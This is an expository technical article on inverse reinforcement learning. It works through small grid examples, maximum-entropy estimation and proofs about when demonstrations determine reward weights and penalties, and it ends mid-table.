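# Feature-based reward functions and the identifiability of penalties in inverse reinforcement learning

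## Reward features, demonstrations and the question of identifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. By then, economists had worked on nearly the same problem for more than a decade under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

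People can often do a task well without being able to state the trade-offs they are making. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which involves balancing following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could write down the exact weight of each factor. An observer can instead record the driving and infer the weights from it. Researchers usually make this manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, in which a negative weight is a penalty. Identifiability is the question of whether the recorded behaviour determines the weights, including the penalties.

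### A journey on a small grid

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left cell of a grid with two rows and three columns, facing east. The goal is the bottom right cell, and the cell between them is mud. Walls and one-way markings leave only two routes, straight through the mud (east, east) or around it by the upper row (north, east, east, south). The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, −2 for each turn, −9 for entering the mud and +20 for reaching the goal.

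The journey is an example of a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. Such a process has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. On this grid every move succeeds. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, by contrast, an action failed 30% of the time and produced a random move. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its return is the discounted sum r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …

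With γ = 1 the muddy route returns 9 and the upper route 10, so the agent should go around. With γ = 0.9 the muddy route returns 7.1 and the upper route about 5.9, because the upper route reaches the goal two steps later and the delayed reward counts for less. The best route changes even though the penalties are the same. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor may therefore attribute the agent's choice to the mud penalty when the real cause is impatience. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often assume the discount factor is known in advance. The remaining grid calculations use γ = 1.

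### Writing the reward with features

The linear reward is

r(s,a) = w·f(s,a),

where f(s,a) is a list of features and w a list of weights, multiplied pair by pair and added up. On the grid each feature is an indicator, equal to 1 when something happens on a move and 0 otherwise:

| Move | Step | Turn | Enters mud | Reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy route: east | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| east | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
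| Upper route: north | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| east | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| east | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| south | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights are (−1, −2, −9, +20). The upper route has four steps, three turns and one arrival, so its return is −4 − 6 + 20 = 10.

Requiring the reward to be linear in its features is less restrictive than it seems. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats Ng and Russell's 2000 argument that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that the designer can put any nonlinearity into the features. If mud matters only in the dark, the designer can add an indicator for "mud and dark". Abbeel and Ng point to the extreme case, a separate feature for every state-action pair, which can express any reward but leaves a great many weights to infer.

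The turn feature works only if the state includes the agent's heading, because r(s,a) can depend only on the current state and action. A move east from the upper left cell is a turn for an agent that came from below but not for one already facing east. Pairing each of the six cells with four headings gives 24 states. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) handled the same difficulty in a model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their states were road segments and their actions were the transitions at intersections, so a state and an action together determined whether the driver went straight, left, right, hard left or hard right.

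A penalty for entering a cell the agent has "visited before" needs a larger state, one that records which cells those are. Each cell adds one bit, so a record of every cell on a five-by-five grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible values. An observer who leaves this record out of the state cannot express the penalty, and the other weights will absorb some of its effect.

The goal indicator equals 1 on the move that enters the goal, after which the agent stays in an absorbing state and incurs no further penalty. Ziebart and colleagues modelled a taxi's destination this way, and assumed that the same weights applied to every trip even though destinations differed. Where moves can fail, the "enters mud" feature depends on where the agent lands as well as on the action it attempted. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow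 features of the state, of the state and action, and of the whole transition.

### What the observer sees and assumes

The observer has the demonstrator's trajectories, the features and, in the standard setting, the transition probabilities, but the data do not include the rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, says this omission makes the problem "inverse". To infer rewards from actions, the observer also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Two such models are common.

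An exactly optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest long-run value. On the grid it goes around the mud every time, so the observer learns only that the penalty for mud is at least the combined penalty for two extra steps and three turns. If the observer knew that the penalty was 1 for a step and 2 for a turn, it could infer a mud penalty of at least 8, but it could not distinguish a penalty of 9 from one of 900 because both produce the same route.

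A soft-optimal demonstrator chooses better actions more often, without always choosing the best:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/T).

Here Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then continuing to act soft-optimally, and T is a temperature. As T falls towards zero, the policy approaches the exactly optimal one. At T = 1 the agent on the grid takes the upper route with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁹), or 73%. How often it goes through the mud shows the size of the gap in value between the routes (1, in units of the temperature), whereas the exactly optimal agent's choices show only which route is better.

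The formula has two interpretations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a demonstrator that maximises return plus a bonus for randomising, which lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes. Economists assume instead that the person always chooses optimally, given payoff shocks that only the person can see. Kang proves that with suitably scaled shocks the two interpretations give the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories. An observer therefore cannot tell from the data which one is true, and the answer does not affect identifiability.

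### Matching features without finding the weights

The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of its features:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ) ].

For the soft-optimal agent on the grid, the feature expectations μ(π) are about 3.46 steps, 2.19 turns, 0.27 entries into mud and 1 arrival. Because the reward is linear in the features, the weights w factor out of the expectation, and the expected return of any policy π is w·μ(π). Expected return therefore depends on the policy only through μ(π).

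Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose an imitating policy comes within a distance ε of them. For any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The imitator's reward is therefore within ε of the demonstrator's whatever the true weights are, so nobody has to know them. For example, if two travellers take the same number of steps and turns, enter the mud equally often and reach the goal equally often, they receive the same total reward under any weights on those four features.

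The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin drops to ε. Some mixture of the listed policies, with one policy drawn at random at the start of each run, then matches the demonstrator to within ε. The weights are used only to find these policies, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

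Their experiments fit that reading. In the first, they divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square regions, with an indicator for each, and found that a few demonstrations brought the learner's return close to the expert's. But they did not compare the learned weights with the true ones, and every true weight was zero or positive, so the experiment did not test whether the method recovers penalties. In the second, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. For the careful style the weights look sensible, with −0.077 on collisions, −0.044 on leaving the road to the left and +0.032 on the right-hand lane. For the style "drive in the middle lane and ignore all other cars", the algorithm produced −0.28 on the left lane and −0.51 on the right, although the demonstrator entered neither and the instructions gave no reason to rank them. The paper disclaims any guarantee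 about these weights.

The guarantee also holds only for rewards that the features can express. On an open three-by-three grid, an agent that starts in the bottom left corner facing east can reach the opposite corner by going north, north, east, east or east, north, north, east. Both routes have four steps and two turns, so they earn the same reward under any weights on steps, turns and arrival. But they pass through different cells, and a puddle that the designer forgot to list may lie on only one of them. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error the features make in describing the reward. The bound is therefore useful only when that error is small.

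### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Many policies, then, can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by the principle of maximum entropy: of all distributions over trajectories that match the observed feature counts, take the most spread out, which adds no preference beyond what the counts require. When transitions are certain, that distribution is

P(τ|w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

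where f(τ) is the total of the features along trajectory τ and Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability of a route by e. (The temperature has disappeared into the scale of the weights.)

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood L is simple:

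∇L(w) = observed feature counts − feature counts expected under w.

If the demonstrator turned less often than the current weights predict, the weight on turning goes down. A program computes the soft-optimal policy for the current weights by working backwards from the end of the journey, then runs the policy forward to get the expected counts. It adjusts the weights based on the difference between the expected and observed counts, and repeats. At the maximum the two sets of counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

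The model must be modified when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer warn that multiplying the formula above by the transition probabilities can favour risky behaviour, because a lucky trajectory with a high enough return gets a high likelihood. They instead present maximum causal entropy, which uses the soft-optimal policy. Its gradient has the same form, but with discounted feature counts.

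The procedure starts with all weights at zero. On the muddy grid, this makes the two routes equally likely, so the model's expected counts are 3 steps, 1.5 turns and 0.5 entries into mud. The demonstrator averaged 3.46, 2.19 and 0.27. The gradient is therefore +0.46 for steps, +0.69 for turns, −0.23 for mud and 0 for the goal, and the first adjustment raises the weight on turning. Because there are only two routes, every later gradient points in the same direction. The ascent ends at about +0.14 for a step, +0.21 for a turn, −0.07 for mud and 0 for the goal, so the penalties on steps and turns have become rewards. These weights send the agent along the upper route 73% of the time, which matches the demonstrator's behavior, and no other weights fit better.

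The optimisation has worked correctly, but the behaviour depends on the weights only through the difference in return between the routes, 2w_step + 3w_turn − w_mud. Any weights that make this difference equal 1 fit perfectly. The weight on the goal cancels out because both routes reach it.

On the grid, the maximum-entropy approach gives a unique distribution over trajectories, but many weight vectors produce that distribution. This contradicts Snoswell and colleagues, who write that the approach gives a unique set of reward parameters and so resolves the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) state the condition for uniqueness more carefully in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For soft-optimal policies, two weight vectors produce the same trajectories exactly when they differ along a direction in which the fitting loss is flat, and the weights are unique only if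 there is no such direction.

### Three questions about identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data on the demonstrator's behaviour would determine it up to a stated set of harmless changes. Rewards, beliefs and discounting together produce a policy, and Rawat and Rust ask whether this mapping can be inverted to recover a single set of them from the policy. When it cannot, more data does not help, because two rewards with the same policy generate the same distribution of trajectories in that environment, and the trajectories are the estimator's only data.

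The setting determines which reward changes are harmless. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, lists rescaling, constant shifts and potential shaping (adding a function of the current state minus that function's discounted expected value at the next state) as harmless under certain conditions. Doubling every weight leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged only if the temperature also doubles. Adding a constant to the reward of every step is harmless when all journeys have the same length, but not on the muddy grid, where the upper route would receive the constant four times and the muddy route twice.

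"Is the reward identifiable?" can then mean three different things.

- **Does the behaviour determine the weights?** Anyone who wants to read a penalty as a measure of what the demonstrator cares about needs a yes here.
- **Does it determine the policy in the same environment?** For prediction or imitation this is enough. The answer can still be no: matching feature counts may leave several policies open, and Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards which agree on everything observed may call for different actions in states the demonstrator never reached.
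- **Does it determine the policy in a new environment?** Training an agent on the inferred reward somewhere else depends on this. So do economists' forecasts of how people would respond to a tax that has never existed.

The muddy grid separates them. Suppose the goal moves one cell further east, beyond the end of the upper row, and again only two routes are open. The muddy route now takes three steps and no turns. The upper route takes five steps and four turns, because the agent has to turn east once more after coming down. The table gives the probability of the upper route under three sets of weights, at temperature 1:

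| Weights (step, turn, mud, goal) | Original grid | Goal moved |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −9, +20 (the true costs) | 73% | 27% |
| −1, 0, −3, +20 | 73% | 73% |
| +0.14, +0.21, −0.07, 0 | 73% | 77% |

Behaviour on the original grid determines the policy but not the weights, and no number of demonstrations from that grid would distinguish the three sets of weights. If the goal moves, that behaviour no longer determines the policy either, because the true weights now favour crossing the mud while the other two sets still send most journeys around it. Rawat and Rust state more generally that rewards differing by potential shaping give identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities but can give different behaviour under another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise distinguish imitation in the original environment, where the distribution of trajectories matters, from transfer to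 a new one, where the reward itself may matter.

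## Proofs about which reward functions produce the same behaviour

On the muddy grid, the observer had to infer four weights from one number, the share of journeys that went through the mud. A richer environment would supply more numbers, but many rewards would still fit even if the observer knew the probability of every action in every state. Proofs published since 2000 describe exactly which rewards these are. In these proofs, r(s,a) can take any value for each state and action. Restricting the reward to a few features can remove some of the ambiguity.

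### An exactly optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal, assuming that the reward R(s) depends only on the state. The actions are numbered so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state, and P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under that action. The state values then satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

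The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a better next state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the step. The agent receives R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) cancels from the comparison and leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

which is one inequality for each state and each alternative action.

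A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these conditions, because all behaviour then earns the same reward. If R satisfies them, so do 1,000R and R/1,000. The sum of any two solutions is also a solution.

How many reward functions the inequalities rule out depends on the demonstrator's behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with two states, where the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. If the agent moves at every step, each state must be at least as good as the other, so their rewards are equal. If it settles in one state, the observer can infer only that this state is at least as good as the other.

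When the reward can also depend on the action, the compatible rewards have the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s,a).

V can be any function of the state. A(s,a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or negative for the others. It measures how much the agent would lose by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. If the demonstrator takes one action in each state, V gives one free number per state and A gives one for each unused action in that state, so there are as many free numbers as rewards to find. The behaviour therefore rules out some reward functions but doesn't determine the reward for any state and action.

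Another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples shows what this does to a penalty. Picture an agent on a path beside a bog, where it can stay on the path or step off, and suppose that nobody who enters the bog gets out. Staying is optimal if

r(stay) ≥ (1 − γ) r(step off) + γ r(bog),

where r(bog) is the best reward per step available in the bog. Take γ = 0.9, a reward of 0 for staying and −1 for each step in the bog. The agent should stay on the path if stepping off costs 1,000, and it should also stay if stepping off earns an immediate reward of 9. An observer who sees it stay cannot infer even the sign of the reward for stepping off.

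Finding a compatible reward is easy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps and notes that computing the compatible set is a linear feasibility problem, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly. The difficulty is choosing among the solutions. Ng and Russell suggested taking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin, but they offered this as a heuristic, and the observed behaviour is no evidence for that reward over the other compatible ones.

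A Bayesian observer might instead start by treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this assumption favours some behaviours over others before the observer has seen any demonstrations. In the bog example, with γ close to 1, stepping off is optimal for two-thirds of these rewards, because the agent can choose between two actions in the bog but has only one if it stays on the path.

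The assumption of optimality also cannot be refuted from one policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a short proof that every policy, in every environment, is optimal under some reward. The reward can be 0 for each action the policy takes and negative for all others, so even random behaviour can count as optimal.

### A soft-optimal demonstrator

A soft-optimal demonstrator provides more information, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much. Write λ for the temperature. The value of a state to a soft-optimal agent is

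V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

so the rule for choosing actions simplifies to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with v = V.

The observer knows π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function v of the state, the formula yields a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. To see why v is the value function, let g(s) be the true value function minus v in state s, divided by λ. Substituting the reward into the equation for V shows that exp(g(s)) is a weighted average of terms of the form exp(γ × the expected g at the next state). The largest g therefore cannot exceed γ times itself, so it is at most zero. By the same argument, the smallest g is at least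 zero, so g is zero in every state.

With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free values, one per state. If all four moves were open in each of the 24 states of the muddy grid, the observer would have 96 unknown rewards and 72 independent numbers from which to infer them.

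One choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). Under this reward every state is worth the same to the agent, so it never needs to look ahead. A driver who avoids a road because it leads to a traffic jam behaves the same as one who dislikes turning onto that road. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behavioural cloning, which fits action probabilities directly to the demonstrations without using a reward, is the same optimisation problem as IRL with rewards of the form λ log π(a|s). Such a reward therefore contains no information beyond the action frequencies.

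### Potential shaping in two states

Any two rewards from Cao and colleagues' formula differ by ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)], where ψ is the difference between their two v functions. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Along a trajectory the added terms are

ψ(s₀) − γψ(s₁) + γψ(s₁) − γ²ψ(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except ψ(s₀). Every trajectory from the same start gains the same amount, so the agent has no reason to change its choices.

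For example, suppose there are two states, dry and mud, and at each step the agent chooses which of them to be in next. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The table gives three rewards:

| Reward | Dry to dry | Dry to mud | Mud to dry | Mud to mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for ending a move in mud | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Charge for starting a move in mud | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Bonus for entering mud, larger charge for leaving | 0 | +1.8 | −4 | −2.2 |

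Under all three reward functions, the agent chooses mud 14% of the time from either state. The penalty for starting a move in mud applies one step later than the penalty for ending a move there, and 2 units one step later are worth 1.8 now. Setting ψ to 0 in the dry state and −2 in the mud turns the penalty for ending a move in mud into the penalty for starting one there. Setting ψ to −4 in the mud instead produces the reward with the entry bonus.

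An observer who wants to know the penalty for stepping into mud could therefore report −1.8, 0 or +1.8, and even unlimited data would not show which is correct. The data do determine the total penalty for entering and leaving the mud, but not how it divides between the two steps. Going from dry to mud and back gives a discounted reward 1.8 lower than staying dry for two steps, whichever reward function the observer picks (for the one with the bonus, 1.8 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.8).

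Adding 1 to all four rewards also leaves the behaviour unchanged. It is potential shaping with ψ = 10 in both states, since 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The same addition can change the behaviour on the muddy grid, because journeys there end and shaping requires ψ to be zero in a terminal state.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Cao and colleagues point out that, in a fixed environment, rewards that produce the same behaviour in an exactly optimal agent can differ by more than shaping, because lowering the reward for unused actions by any amount leaves the behaviour unchanged. For a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature in a fixed environment, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in r(s,a).

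### The temperature and the size of a penalty

Cao and colleagues have to assume that the observer knows λ, because multiplying the rewards and λ by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged. In the two-state example, an agent with λ = 2 and a penalty of 3.6 for ending a move in mud behaves exactly like the one with λ = 1 and a penalty of 1.8.

A statement such as "the driver's penalty for a hard turn is 3.6" is therefore meaningless without a temperature, λ. Researchers usually set λ to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit of measurement, so penalties for two drivers who differ in consistency are in different units. Ratios of penalties are safer because λ cancels. If the shaping ambiguity has already been resolved and one of the penalties is a toll of known size, the observer can use these ratios to express the other penalties in money.

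### What other kinds of data would settle

When the reward can depend on where the agent lands, there is another source of ambiguity besides potential shaping. Suppose a step along a slippery log ends in mud one time in ten. A penalty of 5 for landing in mud and a penalty of 0.5 for stepping onto the log both reduce the expected reward of that step by 0.5, so they lead to the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves each action's average over its possible outcomes. This ambiguity disappears if the observer only wants r(s,a), but it remains if the observer wants to know whether the demonstrator minds the mud or the log.

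Skalse and colleagues catalogued what remains open under different kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each:

| What the observer has | What remains open |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal policy in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories from a soft-optimal policy | The same, plus all rewards on transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Trajectories from an exactly optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the visited states, with rewards almost free elsewhere |
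| The exact return of every full trajectory | Shaping with ψ = 0 at the start, and unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal ψ at all starting states, and unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

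In the comparison data, a person picks the better of two fragments of behaviour. A fragment can be as short as a single move, so the observer can ask about a step into the mud without whatever follows it, which removes the ambiguity due to shaping. Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than error-free ones for the same reason as with soft-optimal demonstrators. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the rate of mistakes measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real mistakes follow a different pattern from the one assumed, the measured gaps will be wrong.

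They also prove that if neither of two sources' ambiguities contains the other, the two sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward function than either does alone. However, most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment. They expect demonstrations in several environments to reduce the ambiguity more.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) confirms that with a soft-optimal demonstrator, all the compatible rewards rank every policy in the same order in the original environment. The three mud rewards differ on single moves but rank policies identically. An exactly optimal demonstrator reveals the best policies but generally not the order of the rest. If someone always picks the first of three options, rewards of 0, −1 and −9 explain the choice as well as 0, −9 and −1. This is a serious gap for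 anyone studying penalties who wants to know which of two violations is worse.

### Continuous states and places nobody reaches

Most of these proofs cover finitely many states and actions, but a car's position and speed are continuous. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result in 2026 to general (Borel) state and action spaces, which include continuous ones. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and let the reward change from step to step. Adding a function h to the reward leaves a soft-optimal agent's distribution of trajectories unchanged exactly when h is the sum of a potential-shaping term and a term that equals zero, with probability one, on the state-action pairs that the agent reaches.

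The second part allows the observer to assign any reward to events that never happen. If no trajectory can enter a fenced field, the reward for standing in it could be plus or minus a million. In a continuous space, the same applies to events with zero probability. A penalty that applies only at exactly 50 km/h doesn't affect the data, but a penalty on all speeds above 50 km/h does.

For soft-optimal demonstrators, this freedom covers only inaccessible places, because such an agent gives some probability to every available action and so eventually reaches everywhere it can. An exactly optimal demonstrator, by contrast, may avoid most of the places it could go. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, which excludes hard constraints, since forbidding an action is equivalent to giving it an infinite penalty. Cao and colleagues make the corresponding assumption that every action has positive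 probability. If an action never occurs, log π(a|s) is minus infinity and their formula gives no finite penalty.

### Deadlines, and weak and strong identifiability

So far the demonstrator has behaved the same way at every step. With a deadline, its behaviour can depend on how many steps remain, which can reveal information about the reward. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied environments with deterministic transitions, a fixed number of steps and a reward that does not change over time. They called a reward weakly identifiable if the behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory up to a common constant, and strongly identifiable if it determines the reward of every state-action pair up to a constant.

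Weak identifiability requires little beyond the maximum-entropy model itself, because the relative frequency of two trajectories from the same start determines their difference in return. The reward in the muddy grid was weakly but not strongly identifiable, because the behaviour determined the difference in return between the routes but not the reward of any single move.

In the two-state example, a deadline helps identify the reward. Suppose the agent starts in the dry state and makes exactly two moves. On the last move, only the immediate reward matters. With a penalty of 1.8 for ending a move in mud, the agent chooses mud 14% of the time on that move. With a penalty of 2 for starting a move in mud, it chooses mud half the time from the dry state, because the penalty would apply only after the deadline. With the bonus for entering mud, it chooses mud 86% of the time. The last move therefore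 separates the three rewards that stationary behaviour could not distinguish. The first move shows how much the agent values being in one state rather than the other, and together the two moves determine all four rewards up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues generalised Kim and colleagues' theorem to random transitions and a known reward at the end. Two conditions are together sufficient: there is some time at which the agent could be in any of the states, and the available action sequences produce as many linearly independent patterns of time spent in each state as there are states. A horizon of d + 1 is enough if transitions are deterministic, the agent can wait in its starting state, and every other state is within d moves.

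The conditions can fail in ordinary settings. If a worker alternates strictly between day and night shifts, adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward has no effect on behaviour, however long the worker is observed. The observer must also see how choices change as the deadline approaches, and the demonstrator must know when the deadline is. Neither requirement is met when a commuter drives until reaching the office, because the trip has no fixed deadline.

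### Demonstrators of unknown rationality

All these results assume that the demonstrator's decision rule is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) considered an observer who has to infer both the reward and the decision rule. Suppose an agent enters the mud 14% of the time. It may dislike mud and usually choose what it prefers. It may instead like mud and systematically choose the worse option, which corresponds to reversing the signs of both λ and r in Cao and colleagues' formula. Or it may have no preferences and follow a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour.

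Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the degenerate explanations, because some of them are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the explanation that the demonstrator follows a habit and wants nothing requires only a description of the habit. They concluded that the observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply. The sign of a penalty, as well as its size, therefore depends on a judgement about the demonstrator's competence.

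The proofs can establish only a limited amount about real people, because each positive result assumes a decision rule that a single stationary policy cannot test. Any policy that gives every action some probability fits the soft-optimal formula under some reward, even if the person chose by flipping a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the person was soft-optimal. The rule is easier to test when the reward must stay the same until a deadline, because some policies that change over time fit no such reward. The negative results carry over better, because an observer who is unsure of the decision rule must still consider all the rewards that were compatible under the soft-optimal rule, along with others.

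Some errors in the assumed rule are harmless, however, and Skalse and Abate worked out which. Besides exactly optimal and soft-optimal agents, they consider Boltzmann-rational ones, which also choose better actions more often but judge each action as though they would behave optimally afterwards. If the observer only needs the best policy in the original environment, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and chooses the best action most often, which is a fairly weak requirement for a human. If the observer needs the correct order of all policies, the only harmless error in either the soft-optimal or the Boltzmann-rational model is a wrong temperature, which rescales every penalty equally. No error is harmless in the exactly optimal model.

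An observer who mistakes a soft-optimal demonstrator for a Boltzmann-rational one can therefore infer the wrong reward. In Lazzati and Metelli's formulas, the reward of a soft-optimal agent includes the term log π(a|s). For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the formula also subtracts the logarithm of the most likely action's probability. At a temperature of 1, this correction adds log 2, or about 0.69, at a junction with two equally good roads, and close to zero where one action is nearly certain. The observer will conclude that the driver likes junctions with equally good roads, when the apparent attraction comes only from the soft-optimal model's bonus for randomising.

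Skalse and Abate also prove that inverse reinforcement learning is not generally robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator is charged only for starting a move in mud. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the 14% frequency implies a charge of 2. With an assumed factor of 0.6, it implies a charge of 3, because a more impatient agent would need a larger charge to behave the same way. For human demonstrators, there may be no single correct factor, since behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically.

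Skalse and Abate's most discouraging theorem shows that, for any decision rule in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, two policies can be arbitrarily close while the rewards behind them are as far apart as possible. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.01 for ending a move in mud, so that it chooses mud 49.75% of the time. If the reward were +0.01, it would choose mud 50.25% of the time. Their measure of distance ignores the overall size of a reward, so these two rewards count as complete opposites, yet a sampling error of half a percentage point could cause one to be mistaken for the other.

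The example depends on a demonstrator who is almost indifferent. When the true frequency is 14%, an error of one percentage point moves the estimated charge only to about 1.7 or 1.9, provided the rest of the model is right. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but does not imply that a typical estimate will be badly wrong. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who used several models of human irrationality from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

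## Proofs about when features determine their weights

In the two-state example, unlimited data could not show whether the agent disliked starting a move in mud or ending one there. But if the observer's only feature is "starts a move in mud", the only weight that fits is −2. Limiting the reward to a short list of features can therefore remove ambiguity that would remain even with more data. Whether it does depends on the features and on how the agent can move, and there is an exact test for it.

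### The test

Let F be a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each feature, so that the weights w produce the rewards Fw. If two weight vectors differ by d, their rewards differ by Fd. Cao and colleagues proved that two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy, at a known temperature, exactly when they differ by potential shaping. The two weight vectors therefore give the same policy exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

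(Fd)(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for every state s and action a.

If d = 0 is the only solution, the policy determines all the weights. If there is another solution, adding any multiple of it to the weights leaves the behaviour unchanged. The policy then determines only the weights whose entry is zero in every solution d.

Features help identify the reward because a shaping term creates ambiguity only if it is also a weighted sum of the features. In an environment with 24 states and four moves, the possible rewards form a 96-dimensional space, and the shaping terms fill 24 of those dimensions. The weighted sums of five randomly chosen features would almost certainly include no shaping term except zero. But designers don't choose features at random, and several natural features do produce shaping terms.

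*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for tasks with a deadline. The method takes all the rewards that explain the policy and keeps those that are weighted sums of the features. If none remain, no weights can explain the policy, so the data can refute a list of features. If several remain, the observer cannot tell them apart. For tasks without a deadline, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) expresses the test as a rank condition. The matrix that combines the columns of F with the columns that generate the shaping terms must have a rank equal to the sum of the two separate ranks.

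Linearly independent features can fail this test. Independence ensures that different weights produce different rewards, but different rewards can still produce the same policy. Take the features "starts a move in mud" and "ends a move in mud", with γ = 0.9:

| Feature | Dry to dry | Dry to mud | Mud to dry | Mud to mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in mud | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in mud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
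| Starts − 0.9 × ends | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

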